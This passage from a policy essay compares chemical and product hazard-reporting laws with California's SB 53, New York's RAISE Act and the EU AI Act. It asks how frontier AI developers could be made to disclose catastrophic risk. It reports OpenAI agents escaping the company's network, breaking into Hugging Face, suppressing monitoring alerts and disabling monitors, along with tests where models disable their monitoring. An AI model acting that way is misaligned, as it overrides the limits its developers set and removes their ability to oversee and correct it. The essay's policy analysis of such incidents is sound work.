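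Chakravorti notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. In the statement he proposes, a company would have to disclose who checks an AI system's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. A company could answer these questions precisely, and an outsider could check the answers. The same questions would be useful for catastrophic risk if they were asked about an unreleased model and the safety team member checking it.

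The register is a less suitable model for catastrophic risk because it draws on harms that have already happened, which do not include the danger that the example executive fears. Several of its examples also involve other companies' systems, and Anthropic could reasonably say that it is not the right company to account for them.

Enforcement is the other weakness. Chakravorti suggests that the company file the statement, but a voluntary statement can be vague, and he already complains that Anthropic's benefit disclosures describe effort rather than results. The Delaware Code offers a partial remedy by allowing a public benefit corporation's charter or bylaws to require that its benefit statement be public, appear more often and follow an outside standard. Anthropic could adopt Chakravorti's questions as that standard without waiting for new legislation. It could also require the statement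 to report the range of risk estimates among its senior staff, which would reveal a chief executive's 15% estimate without naming anyone.

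## Right-to-know and hazard-reporting laws

Since the 1970s, American statutes have required chemical companies and makers of consumer products to disclose dangers, whatever their charters say. These laws impose some of the clearest affirmative duties to disclose in American law. Some give the people exposed information about hazards, while others require a company to report what it has learned to a government agency, which then decides what to do. The five main examples apply to chemicals and physical goods, not to AI models.

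| Law | Trigger | Who must hear | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxics Release Inventory (1986) | A factory handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical in a year, often 10,000 or 25,000 pounds | The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes the data, and the state | July 1 each year | Originally up to $25,000 a day, since raised for inflation |
| Hazard communication standard (1983) | Workers may be exposed to a hazardous chemical | The workers | Before they start work with it | In 2025, up to $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful one |
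| California's Proposition 65 (1986) | A business knowingly exposes people to a listed chemical | The people exposed | Before the exposure | Up to $2,500 a day for each violation |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) (1976) | Information suggests that a chemical presents a substantial risk | EPA | 30 days, or at once in an emergency | In 2025, just under $50,000 a day; prison is possible |
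| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) (1972) | Information suggests a hazardous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death | The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | 24 hours | $120,000 per violation, up to $17.15 million for a related series; prison is possible |

### Informing the people exposed

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people living nearby. Eight months later, a leak at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia, sent more than 100 people to the hospital. Congress responded with a right-to-know law that created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of how much of each listed chemical a factory releases. The law doesn't limit the releases, because Congress relied on publicity to reduce them.

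The hazard communication standard applies inside the workplace. A chemical's maker must review the scientific evidence, label the container and write a safety data sheet, and employers must train workers to use the label and data sheet. The maker doesn't have to run its own tests, but it must add significant new information to the data sheet within three months.

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A business can skip the warning for a carcinogen if it proves that a lifetime of exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people, a risk 15,000 times lower than a 15% chance of death.

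Proposition 65 and the Toxics Release Inventory are easy to apply because a company only has to check whether its chemical is on a list. But they don't cover dangers that officials haven't listed yet, which would probably include a frontier AI developer's most alarming discovery.

### Informing an agency

Instead of using a list, Section 8(e) covers anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical and obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. Under EPA guidance (2003), a risk is substantial if the seriousness and likelihood of the effect make it a considerable concern, regardless of the chemical's economic benefits. For the most serious effects, such as cancer and birth defects, the agency assumes that people are exposed to any chemical on the market.

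A company should not wait for conclusive proof, and even preliminary results can be reportable. It doesn't have to report what the agency already knows, what a scientific journal has published, or what only confirms a well-established effect. The agency proposed changes to its guidance in 1993 and received comments from 49 companies and industry associations. Commenters asked for "bright lines" to show what they had to report.

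The guidance attributes to a company whatever any employee capable of appreciating the information knows, so executives can't excuse a failure to report by saying that the information never left the laboratory. Employees have their own duty to report, but they can meet it by following a proper internal procedure, if the company has set one up. The company must then tell them in writing whether it passed the information on to EPA and, if it didn't, that they have a protected right to report it to EPA themselves. Roger Boisjoly had no such route after Morton Thiokol's managers overruled him. The officers in charge of reporting remain personally liable, and EPA's *Reporting Requirements* describes this liability as civil, criminal or both.

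Section 15(b) has a very similar trigger but a much shorter deadline. CPSC gives companies 24 hours to report, although a company that is truly unsure whether it must report can normally investigate for up to ten working days. The duty can apply even if nobody has been hurt, and CPSC staff advise companies, "when in doubt, report." Companies also can't avoid the duty by ignoring complaints, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) treats them as knowing whatever they would have learned with due care.

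Reporting to an agency does not always inform the public. CPSC generally has to keep companies' hazard reports confidential until it files a complaint, reaches a settlement or publishes a safety finding, so a family may keep using a product that its maker has already reported. Chemical companies have less protection because they generally can't claim confidentiality for health and safety studies, according to EPA's FAQ *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*.

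### What DuPont knew about PFOA

From 1951, DuPont used the chemical PFOA in making Teflon products at a plant outside Parkersburg, West Virginia. In 1981 the company studied pregnant workers and their babies and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. Later that decade, it learned that tap water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than its own safety guideline allowed. The EPA learned of both findings only in March 2001, from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained company documents through a lawsuit against DuPont.

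In its memo on the settlement, EPA (2013) calculated the largest possible penalty for withholding the 1981 study. DuPont had been silent for 5,709 days when the maximum was $25,000 a day and for 1,495 days when it was $27,500:

5,709 × $25,000 + 1,495 × $27,500 = $183.8 million

The agency doubted that it could collect this much. If the judge counted only the five years before the agency filed its complaint, the maximum would be $16.6 million. If the judge instead found that the silence had not directly disrupted the agency's work, the agency would divide the $183.8 million by 30 under its policy, leaving $6.1 million. DuPont was ready to argue that the study only confirmed what animal data had already suggested.

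In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay the EPA a $10.25 million penalty and to spend another $6.25 million on research and school science programs. The settlement covered eight alleged violations, seven of them under section 8(e). ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA* reports that the company admitted no liability. The $10.25 million was the largest administrative penalty the agency had ever obtained, but it equaled roughly two days of DuPont's profit, which had been about $1.8 billion the year before.

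EPA reported that companies submitted significantly more risk information after it filed the first complaint in 2004. That suggests enforcement works, though the agency was defending its own settlement. Enforcement may have had less effect on DuPont, which paid $3.3 million in 2010 over other unreported chemical risks, according to the Center for Public Integrity. A company has little financial reason to report a study if it expects to keep it hidden for 20 years and then pay two days' profit.

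### Prison for two Gree USA executives

Charley Loh and Simon Chu part-owned and ran Gree USA, which sold dehumidifiers made by its parent company in China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Objections to Presentence Report and Sentencing Memorandum* (2024), Loh knew by July 2012 that some of the machines could overheat and catch fire, and he warned that they should be recalled. That September, he and Chu met the manufacturer's representatives and agreed to "handle it cold" for six to nine months. Their own lawyer told them that they had to report the problem. They kept selling the machines with false safety certifications. When they reported the problem in March and April 2013, they gave the Consumer Product Safety Commission misleading information.

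Prosecutors said the two men sold 285,596 defective dehumidifiers to American retailers in the first four months of 2013, according to Courthouse News' *California executives sent to prison for selling dangerous dehumidifiers* (2025). Recall notices linked a larger group of Gree dehumidifiers to more than 450 fires.

In November 2023 a jury convicted both men of failing to report and of conspiring to defraud the United States, the same kind of charge Boeing faced. The jury acquitted them of wire fraud (U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California, *Corporate Executives Sentenced to Federal Prison for Failing to Report Defective Dehumidifiers*). The case shows that executives can go to prison for hiding a hazard from an agency even when a jury doesn't convict them of defrauding anyone else.

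On June 16, 2025, Judge Dale Fischer sentenced Chu to 38 months in prison and a $5,000 fine, and Loh, the chief executive, to 40 months and a $12,000 fine. Prosecutors had asked for up to ten years each and the defense for probation. Both men appealed, according to Cooley's *First Ever Sentencing of Corporate Executives for Failure to Report* (2025). Loh's lawyer complained that the Chinese executives who had pressed for the delay escaped punishment, while three Gree companies resolved their own criminal case for $91 million. His complaint about fairness had some merit, but it doesn't excuse Loh, who had a separate duty to report.

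These were the first executives charged under the act for failing to report. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Executives Sentenced Under CPSA for Not Reporting Product Hazards* (2025) traces the power to punish individuals this way to amendments Congress passed in 2008. Companies have also faced criminal fines. In April 2026 a court fined Royal Sovereign $8 million for willfully failing to report dangerous air conditioners, according to Peters & Peters' *Royal Sovereign International Inc. fined for wilfully failing to report* (2026).

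For a frontier developer, the threat of prison would matter far more than the civil penalties. The *CAP Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Welch's office gives the current cap as $17.15 million for a related series of violations and argues that heavier penalties would make companies invest in safety. That cap is about 0.001% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation.

### Whether disclosure changes conduct

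The first Toxics Release Inventory data came out in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that the companies in it lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value that day, relative to what the market's movements would have predicted. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) followed the 40 companies whose shares had fallen most sharply and found that they later cut their emissions more than other companies in their industries. These 40 were not a random sample, so something else might explain the difference, but it is what one would expect if publicity led companies to pollute less.

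Factories' reported releases of the chemicals first listed in the inventory fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999. Congress also tightened air-pollution law in 1990, so the decline cannot all be attributed to the inventory. The factories supplied these figures themselves, and when de Marchi and Hamilton compared them with government air-monitor readings in a 2006 study, the readings did not always show a matching fall. For lead and nitric acid, the reported figures also lacked the pattern of first digits that genuine measurements usually have, which suggests that some factories guessed or falsified them.

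A study of drinking water gives stronger evidence. From the late 1990s, American water suppliers had to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations, and those serving at least 10,000 people had to mail it. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They compared changes in violations at suppliers that had to mail reports with changes at smaller ones that didn't, and estimated that mailing reduced total violations by 30% to 44% and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

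Most of these customers could not switch to another supplier, so any pressure probably came through complaints and local politics. That makes the result more relevant to catastrophic risk, which people can't avoid by changing chatbots. But in a later study with Jessoe, the same researchers found that some suppliers avoided violations by taking extra water samples to bring the share of contaminated ones below the limit. An AI developer that had to publish its models' failure rate could similarly lower it by adding easy tests.

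Proposition 65 shows how warnings can lose their value. Businesses can be sued for failing to warn but usually face no penalty for unnecessary warnings, so they post signs in parking garages, hotels and restaurants. Private citizens can sue and keep a quarter of any penalty, which gives lawyers a reason to look for missing signs. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, a chemical that forms when beans roast. California then exempted coffee because the evidence did not show that drinking it posed a significant cancer risk. Some businesses have challenged the warnings on free-speech grounds.

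Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2016) criticize "wolf or puppy" warnings, which use the same alarming words for large and trivial risks. People who see these warnings everywhere may worry about trivial risks or stop noticing large ones. The same could happen if every AI product carried a warning about extinction.

A warning law can change what companies sell even if shoppers ignore the warnings. Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed 32 business leaders, and 78% said that Proposition 65 had prompted their companies to reformulate products. The group was small and describing its own conduct, but its account is plausible because removing a chemical also removes the risk of a lawsuit. A frontier developer required to warn about superintelligence in general would have no equivalent ingredient to remove.

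### The worst-case scenarios

Publishing information about a hazard can also help someone exploit it. In 1990 Congress required plants that store large amounts of dangerous chemicals to describe their worst possible accident, including how far a gas release could spread and how many people lived within that distance. The first plans were due in June 1999, and the EPA intended to put them on the internet. The FBI warned that terrorists could search them for the plant whose destruction would kill the most people.

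That August, Congress barred the agency from releasing the scenarios for a year while the government weighed the terrorist threat against the benefits of openness. The rules that followed in 2000 let people read the scenarios in at least 50 government reading rooms. Visitors could take notes but not make photocopies. They could see the scenarios for any plant that endangered their home or workplace, and for up to ten others a month. Plants also had to hold public meetings, though small businesses could post a summary instead.

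This was a reasonable compromise because residents could learn about the plant next door, while an attacker could not easily rank every plant in the country. But journalists could not easily rank them either, and such comparisons had made the Toxics Release Inventory effective. Removing the hazard protected people better than either secrecy or publicity. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, Washington's main sewage plant quickly replaced its chlorine gas with bleach, which is safer.

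An AI law could make a similar distinction. If tests showed that a model could help people make a biological weapon, its developer could publish that conclusion and the safeguards it had added, but give the test prompts and the model's answers only to officials.

### A substantial-risk law for AI

Section 8(e) and section 15(b) apply to information that supports a finding of risk, not to opinions. In its answers to common questions, EPA says companies don't have to prepare risk assessments, and that modeling alone is not reportable, though it can help interpret measured data. If a risk assessment relies on new evidence of widespread exposure, the company should consider reporting the evidence and can choose whether to attach the assessment. A chemical executive who privately put the chance of a poisoning disaster at 15% would have nothing to report unless the company had data that supported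 the fear.

A version for AI might read:

> If a company that develops or deploys a frontier AI model obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the model presents a substantial risk of catastrophe, the company must inform the Agency within 30 days, or within 24 hours if the danger is immediate, unless it knows that the Agency already has the information.

The law should cover models that a company uses only internally, just as section 8(e) covers chemicals that a company makes only for product research. It should also treat each new model separately. Otherwise, a developer could say that its latest model's attempts to evade monitoring only confirmed a well-known problem. EPA similarly treats contamination at a new site as new information even when the chemical's dangers are well known.

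| What the developer has | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in which models disable their monitoring in a fifth of long tasks | Yes | A measured hazard in a particular model |
| Logs of agents crossing the company's internet boundary without permission | Yes, perhaps within 24 hours | An actual loss of control |
| Complaints from staff that nobody is monitoring the newest models | Uncertain | Evidence about the company's precautions, not directly about the model |
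| No plan for aligning superintelligence | Probably not | Concerns a system that the company has not built |
| The example executive's 15% estimate | No | A belief |

The second row resembles what happened at OpenAI, whose agents first crossed its internet boundary on May 26, 2026. If an employee who understood the significance had noticed that day, a report would have been due by June 25 even under the 30-day deadline, before the agents broke into Hugging Face in July. An official might then have asked OpenAI to stop the tests. But a reporting duty would not have helped if OpenAI had failed to notice the breach, or if the agency had lacked staff who could recognize the danger in time.

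A developer might therefore decide to run fewer tests. Section 8(e) doesn't require companies to search for risks, although EPA warns that negligence or deliberate avoidance is no excuse. That warning is effective when a company ignores complaints that any careful competitor would investigate. It is weaker for AI because developers disagree about which tests a careful company would run, so the law would need to require some tests.

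The agency would also have to explain what counts as a substantial risk. Chemical companies can often compare a measurement with an official safety limit, but no such limit exists for how often a model evades its monitors. If the agency adopted CPSC's advice to report when in doubt, it might receive thousands of reports of trivial incidents and overlook important ones. It could reduce the problem by publishing examples of reportable results and revising them every few months.

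Forecasts are the hardest case. Suppose a developer's current models pass every test, but its researchers project from unpublished results that the next model will be able to escape the company's control. EPA's rule on modeling suggests that the projection alone would not be reportable, but waiting for a measurement would mean building the dangerous model first. An AI law could require a developer to report any such written projection that it uses to decide whether to train a model, along with the data behind it. The example executive could still keep the 15% estimate private, but not unpublished results that reasonably supported it. If the estimate came only from published research and intuition, the law would not require any disclosure.

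## Laws that require frontier AI developers to report risk

Parts of a hazard-reporting law for AI already exist. On September 29, 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the first state law specifically about frontier AI safety. He described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York, Illinois and Connecticut have since passed their own laws, and the European Union has similar rules. These laws mostly concern what companies test, find and plan, but California's also restricts what companies may say about catastrophic risk.

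### Who and what SB 53 covers

The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. Anyone who trains one, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, together with its affiliates. A computing threshold is easy to apply, but it misses dangerous models trained with less computing. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

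SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
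- evading the control of its developer or user.

The catastrophe that the example executive fears would easily kill more than 50 people. But the 15% estimate is for AI in general, including rivals' models, while SB 53 covers only risks from the developer's own models. It also doesn't cover a gradual loss of human control that involves no single incident.

### What companies must publish and report

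SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they identify dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, use outside evaluators and respond to incidents. The biggest developers were already publishing such documents voluntarily, but SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its own published rules, which gives companies a reason to write vague ones.

A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders were involved. It can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains why and keeps the unredacted version for five years.

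A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, including models it has not released. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request.

The 15% estimate would not have to appear in any of these documents, because a private hunch about AI in general is not an assessment of a particular company's models. But if the safety team assessed how likely the company's own agents were to escape its control and kill more than 50 people, the company would have to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of that assessment.

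The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can seek it. Amendments to the bill reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. $1 million is less than a millionth of the value of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Smaller frontier developers must obey some of the same rules but face no civil penalty under the law for breaking them.

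### Whether a denial in an interview breaks the law

SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their frameworks. An amendment added an exception for statements that were made in good faith and were "reasonable under the circumstances".

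The wording does not limit the ban to official documents, so it could apply to a television interview. The ban binds the developer, but courts normally treat a chief executive's statements about the company's products as the company's own. The company rather than the executive would pay the penalty.

The example executive's denial, "There is no realistic prospect of AI causing a catastrophe", might still fall outside the ban. The company could argue that it was about AI in general, or that the executive's fears concerned models nobody had trained yet. "None of our models could cause a catastrophe" would be easier to challenge. The executive's emails could show that the statement was not made in good faith, but the state would probably also need test results or similar evidence that it was false or misleading. Investors suing over an insincere opinion face a similar difficulty after *Omnicare*.

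The state would have a stronger case against the half-truth about passed safety tests, because the ban covers misleading statements as well as false ones. Saying "our new model passed every safety test we gave it" could violate SB 53 if the company knew that the tests were too weak to rule out a serious danger. Unlike a plaintiff in an ordinary fraud case, the state would not have to prove that anyone relied on the claim or lost money.

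A statement must be reasonable as well as sincere to qualify for the exception. If someone who shared Yann LeCun's view that the danger is imaginary said so on behalf of a frontier developer, a court would have to decide whether the statement was reasonable. Judges would then be assessing one side of a disagreement among experts, which is one reason to expect a free-speech challenge.

### Whether the ban rewards silence

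One objection to SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk is that a company can be punished for what it says about the subject but not for refusing to discuss it, so a cautious lawyer would recommend silence. The usual reply is that other clauses of SB 53 require large developers to discuss catastrophic risk in frameworks and model reports. The penalty for bad-faith falsehoods should make these detailed disclosures more accurate.

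This reply holds for written reports but not for interviews, which no clause requires anyone to give. The example executive could decline every question about extinction and leave the safety team to publish its assessments. But an executive who wants to warn people has little to fear from the ban, because a sincere and reasonable warning is exempt even if it proves wrong.

Candor is riskier under other laws. In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman, Amodei, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg on the dangers of AI and says the companies "have been frank" about them. The groups cite these statements as evidence that the companies knew the risks they were taking.

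A few days later, California sued OpenAI, alleging in part that its assurances about safety were deceptive. The advocacy groups mainly object to what the companies are building, so silence would not satisfy them, even if an executive concluded that warnings and reassurances were both dangerous.

### Records that investors can check

*New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) warns companies that the new reports may be compared with what they tell investors. Its main example is Cruise, a self-driving car company owned by General Motors. In October 2023 one of Cruise's cars hit a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although reporting rules required it to tell regulators what actually happened. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge let key claims proceed after comparing the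 regulatory record with Cruise's public statements.

The same judge found Cruise's description of its cars as "fully driverless" too loose to support a claim, because reasonable investors would take it to mean only that no safety driver was in the car. The judge distinguished this from "Level 4 autonomy," which had a technical definition that a court could check.

An AI developer could have the same problem if it reported in its quarterly summary to the Office of Emergency Services that agents had evaded monitoring, and its chief executive then told investors the agents were fully under control. The summary would be confidential, but investors who sued could ask the company for its own copy.

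Pao and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies, recommend a shared review process for all statements about AI. They also suggest plain, nontechnical language in public because it is harder to test against a definition. Such language may prevent lawsuits, but recommending it also encourages the kind of vague phrasing that Jacob Coxon complained about.

### Which incidents count

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. There are four kinds of incident:

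1. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
2. the developer loses control of a model, and somebody is killed or injured;
3. somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this leads to death or injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to provoke such behavior.

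Only the fourth category covers a near miss. According to the California State Assembly, amendments narrowed some of the categories to incidents that cause harm. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no reported injuries, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fit the fourth category. OpenAI could argue that its agents escaped without deceiving it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a later discovery that agents OpenAI was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The state would have a better case over this discovery, but the two sides could still dispute whether the agents' abilities materially increased catastrophic risk.

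The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Under SB 53's definition, OpenAI would not have had to report any of these incidents unless someone was hurt or a model deceived the company in the way the definition specifies.

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It would have covered incidents that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of serious harm, such as a model acting without a user's request. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to SB 53.

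The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to comply and also sets deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The Hugging Face break-in appears to be such a breach, though OpenAI could argue that the experimental models involved were not on the European market.

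| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or health | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or health | Between 2 and 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
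| Risk assessments | Published summaries for new models, confidential summaries for internal use | A published report for new models, confidential summaries of risk assessments | Detailed reports to the EU's AI Office |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Narrow definitions spare an agency from trivial reports, but an agency that hears only about injuries learns of a danger after someone has been hurt. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, says California will need to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. A sensible first step would be to require companies to report every unauthorized escape onto the internet. Eighty such reports would not overwhelm an agency, and they could have revealed a pattern.

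### Europe's request for a probability

The European code comes closer than SB 53 to requiring a numerical estimate of risk. Its safety chapter commits developers to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk a model poses, including loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The estimate can be a score or a description instead of a percentage, so a developer could write "low". It is the company's assessment of a particular model, not the chief executive's opinion about AI in general. If the example executive privately thought the company's estimate was far too low, the code would not clearly require them to say so. But the European Commission can demand information from a developer under the AI Act and fine it for a misleading answer.

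### Protection for employees who speak

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They said ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
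- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organization;
- let employees discuss risks publicly while protecting trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

Under SB 53, a developer may not punish or silence a covered employee who has reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose "a specific and substantial danger" because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's rules. The employee can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

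Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Connecticut's SB 5 has a similar rule on quarterly reports. These rules make it harder for a chief executive to keep the board from hearing about a danger that staff have reported, which was part of the problem at Blue Bell.

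According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it is a major success that employees can report many more safety problems to the authorities. But SB 53's special protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes late amendments for narrowing eligibility. Legislators also removed contractors from the special protections.

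According to a critique in Tech Policy Press, the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is too high for a whistleblower to meet. But an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof of it, so the statute is a little easier to satisfy than this suggests. A general fear that superintelligence will go badly still might not be specific enough.

SB 53 also does not provide the right to speak publicly that the letter demands. It protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, none of whom has to pass the warning on to the public. Coxon posted his warning on X instead of sending it to an official, and he may not have been a covered employee because he worked on pretraining. Evan Hubinger's job makes him more likely to be covered, but SB 53 would not have protected his public post either.

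### Early enforcement and the response in Congress

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as a high cybersecurity risk, without following its own framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it had complied because it read the framework as requiring the disputed safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. The dispute shows how ambiguous wording in a framework can protect the company that wrote it.

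California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September 2026 as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also says the office was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law. Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. The complaint's title cites the Unfair Competition Law and the law on public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state sue a business for breaking many other laws.

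The California Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI in the complaint of answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. The office alleges that OpenAI learned about the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had been singled out in the suit over a problem every major lab had identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports. The office also seeks the profits from the allegedly risky practices, and losing them could cost OpenAI far more than SB 53's penalties.

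*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress could still override these laws, and California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. In November 2025, 36 attorneys general opposed including a provision to override state AI laws in the annual defense bill, according to *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). Congress passed the bill without the provision. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

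After Coxon's warning in September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes their main ideas:

- Ted Lieu, a Democrat, was promoting a bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems.
- Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar said they would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
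- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI.

The bills would regulate how companies build AI, but they would not require executives to state a probability of catastrophe. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on AI's catastrophic risks. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (2026) reports that two months later, a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic.

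Coxon's warning did not persuade everyone in Congress. One senior Democrat on a committee told Solender that people who bring such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. A law that only produced alarming percentages might therefore have little effect on the officials it was meant to inform.

### What experts thought would work

The research organization RAND asked 24 US-based experts in AI technology and policy to evaluate 11 categories of legal and policy measures against catastrophic AI harms (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, 2026). The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds, here three in January and February 2025, and can revise their views after seeing the group's responses.

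The experts were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and by the end they were more skeptical about feasibility. They considered incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, the two most promising categories. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on who can develop or use AI among the least promising. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

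This is modest support for disclosure laws, because an incentive to disclose is not an obligation. The group was also small. It answered before SB 53 existed and before AI agents had broken into other companies, so views on feasibility may have changed. Romanosky and colleagues also suggest structured disclosure programs and legal protection for researchers who look for dangers. Both would give the public better evidence than an executive's unsupported estimate.

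### Requiring executives to disclose their beliefs

None of these laws requires a chief executive to disclose a personal estimate of catastrophic risk. A legislature that wanted this information could require each frontier developer to survey its senior staff anonymously every year and publish the range and median of their answers. The survey would have to specify the outcome, the period, and what respondents should assume rivals and governments will do. Readers would learn much more from, for example, a range of 2% to 40% with a median of 15% than from a general statement that concerns exist.

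A survey's weakness is that staff would know how the results might affect the company, so employees with shares might give lower figures and those who wanted regulation might give higher ones. A company could also promote optimists. Even so, a sudden rise in the median from one year to the next would give officials good reason to ask what had changed.

Requiring the chief executive to publish a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe would be worse than requiring the company to report test results. An executive could still claim not to have an estimate, and the requirement would also raise a harder free-speech problem.

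A signed certification would be more useful. Since 2002, chief executives of listed US companies have had to certify that, as far as they know, their financial reports contain no material falsehoods or misleading omissions. An AI law could require a similar certification for every catastrophic-risk report and penalize executives who knowingly certify a false one. The example executive could then keep the 15% figure private, but could not legally sign a report that omitted test results or internal warnings they knew to be material.

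## Free-speech limits on compelled risk disclosure

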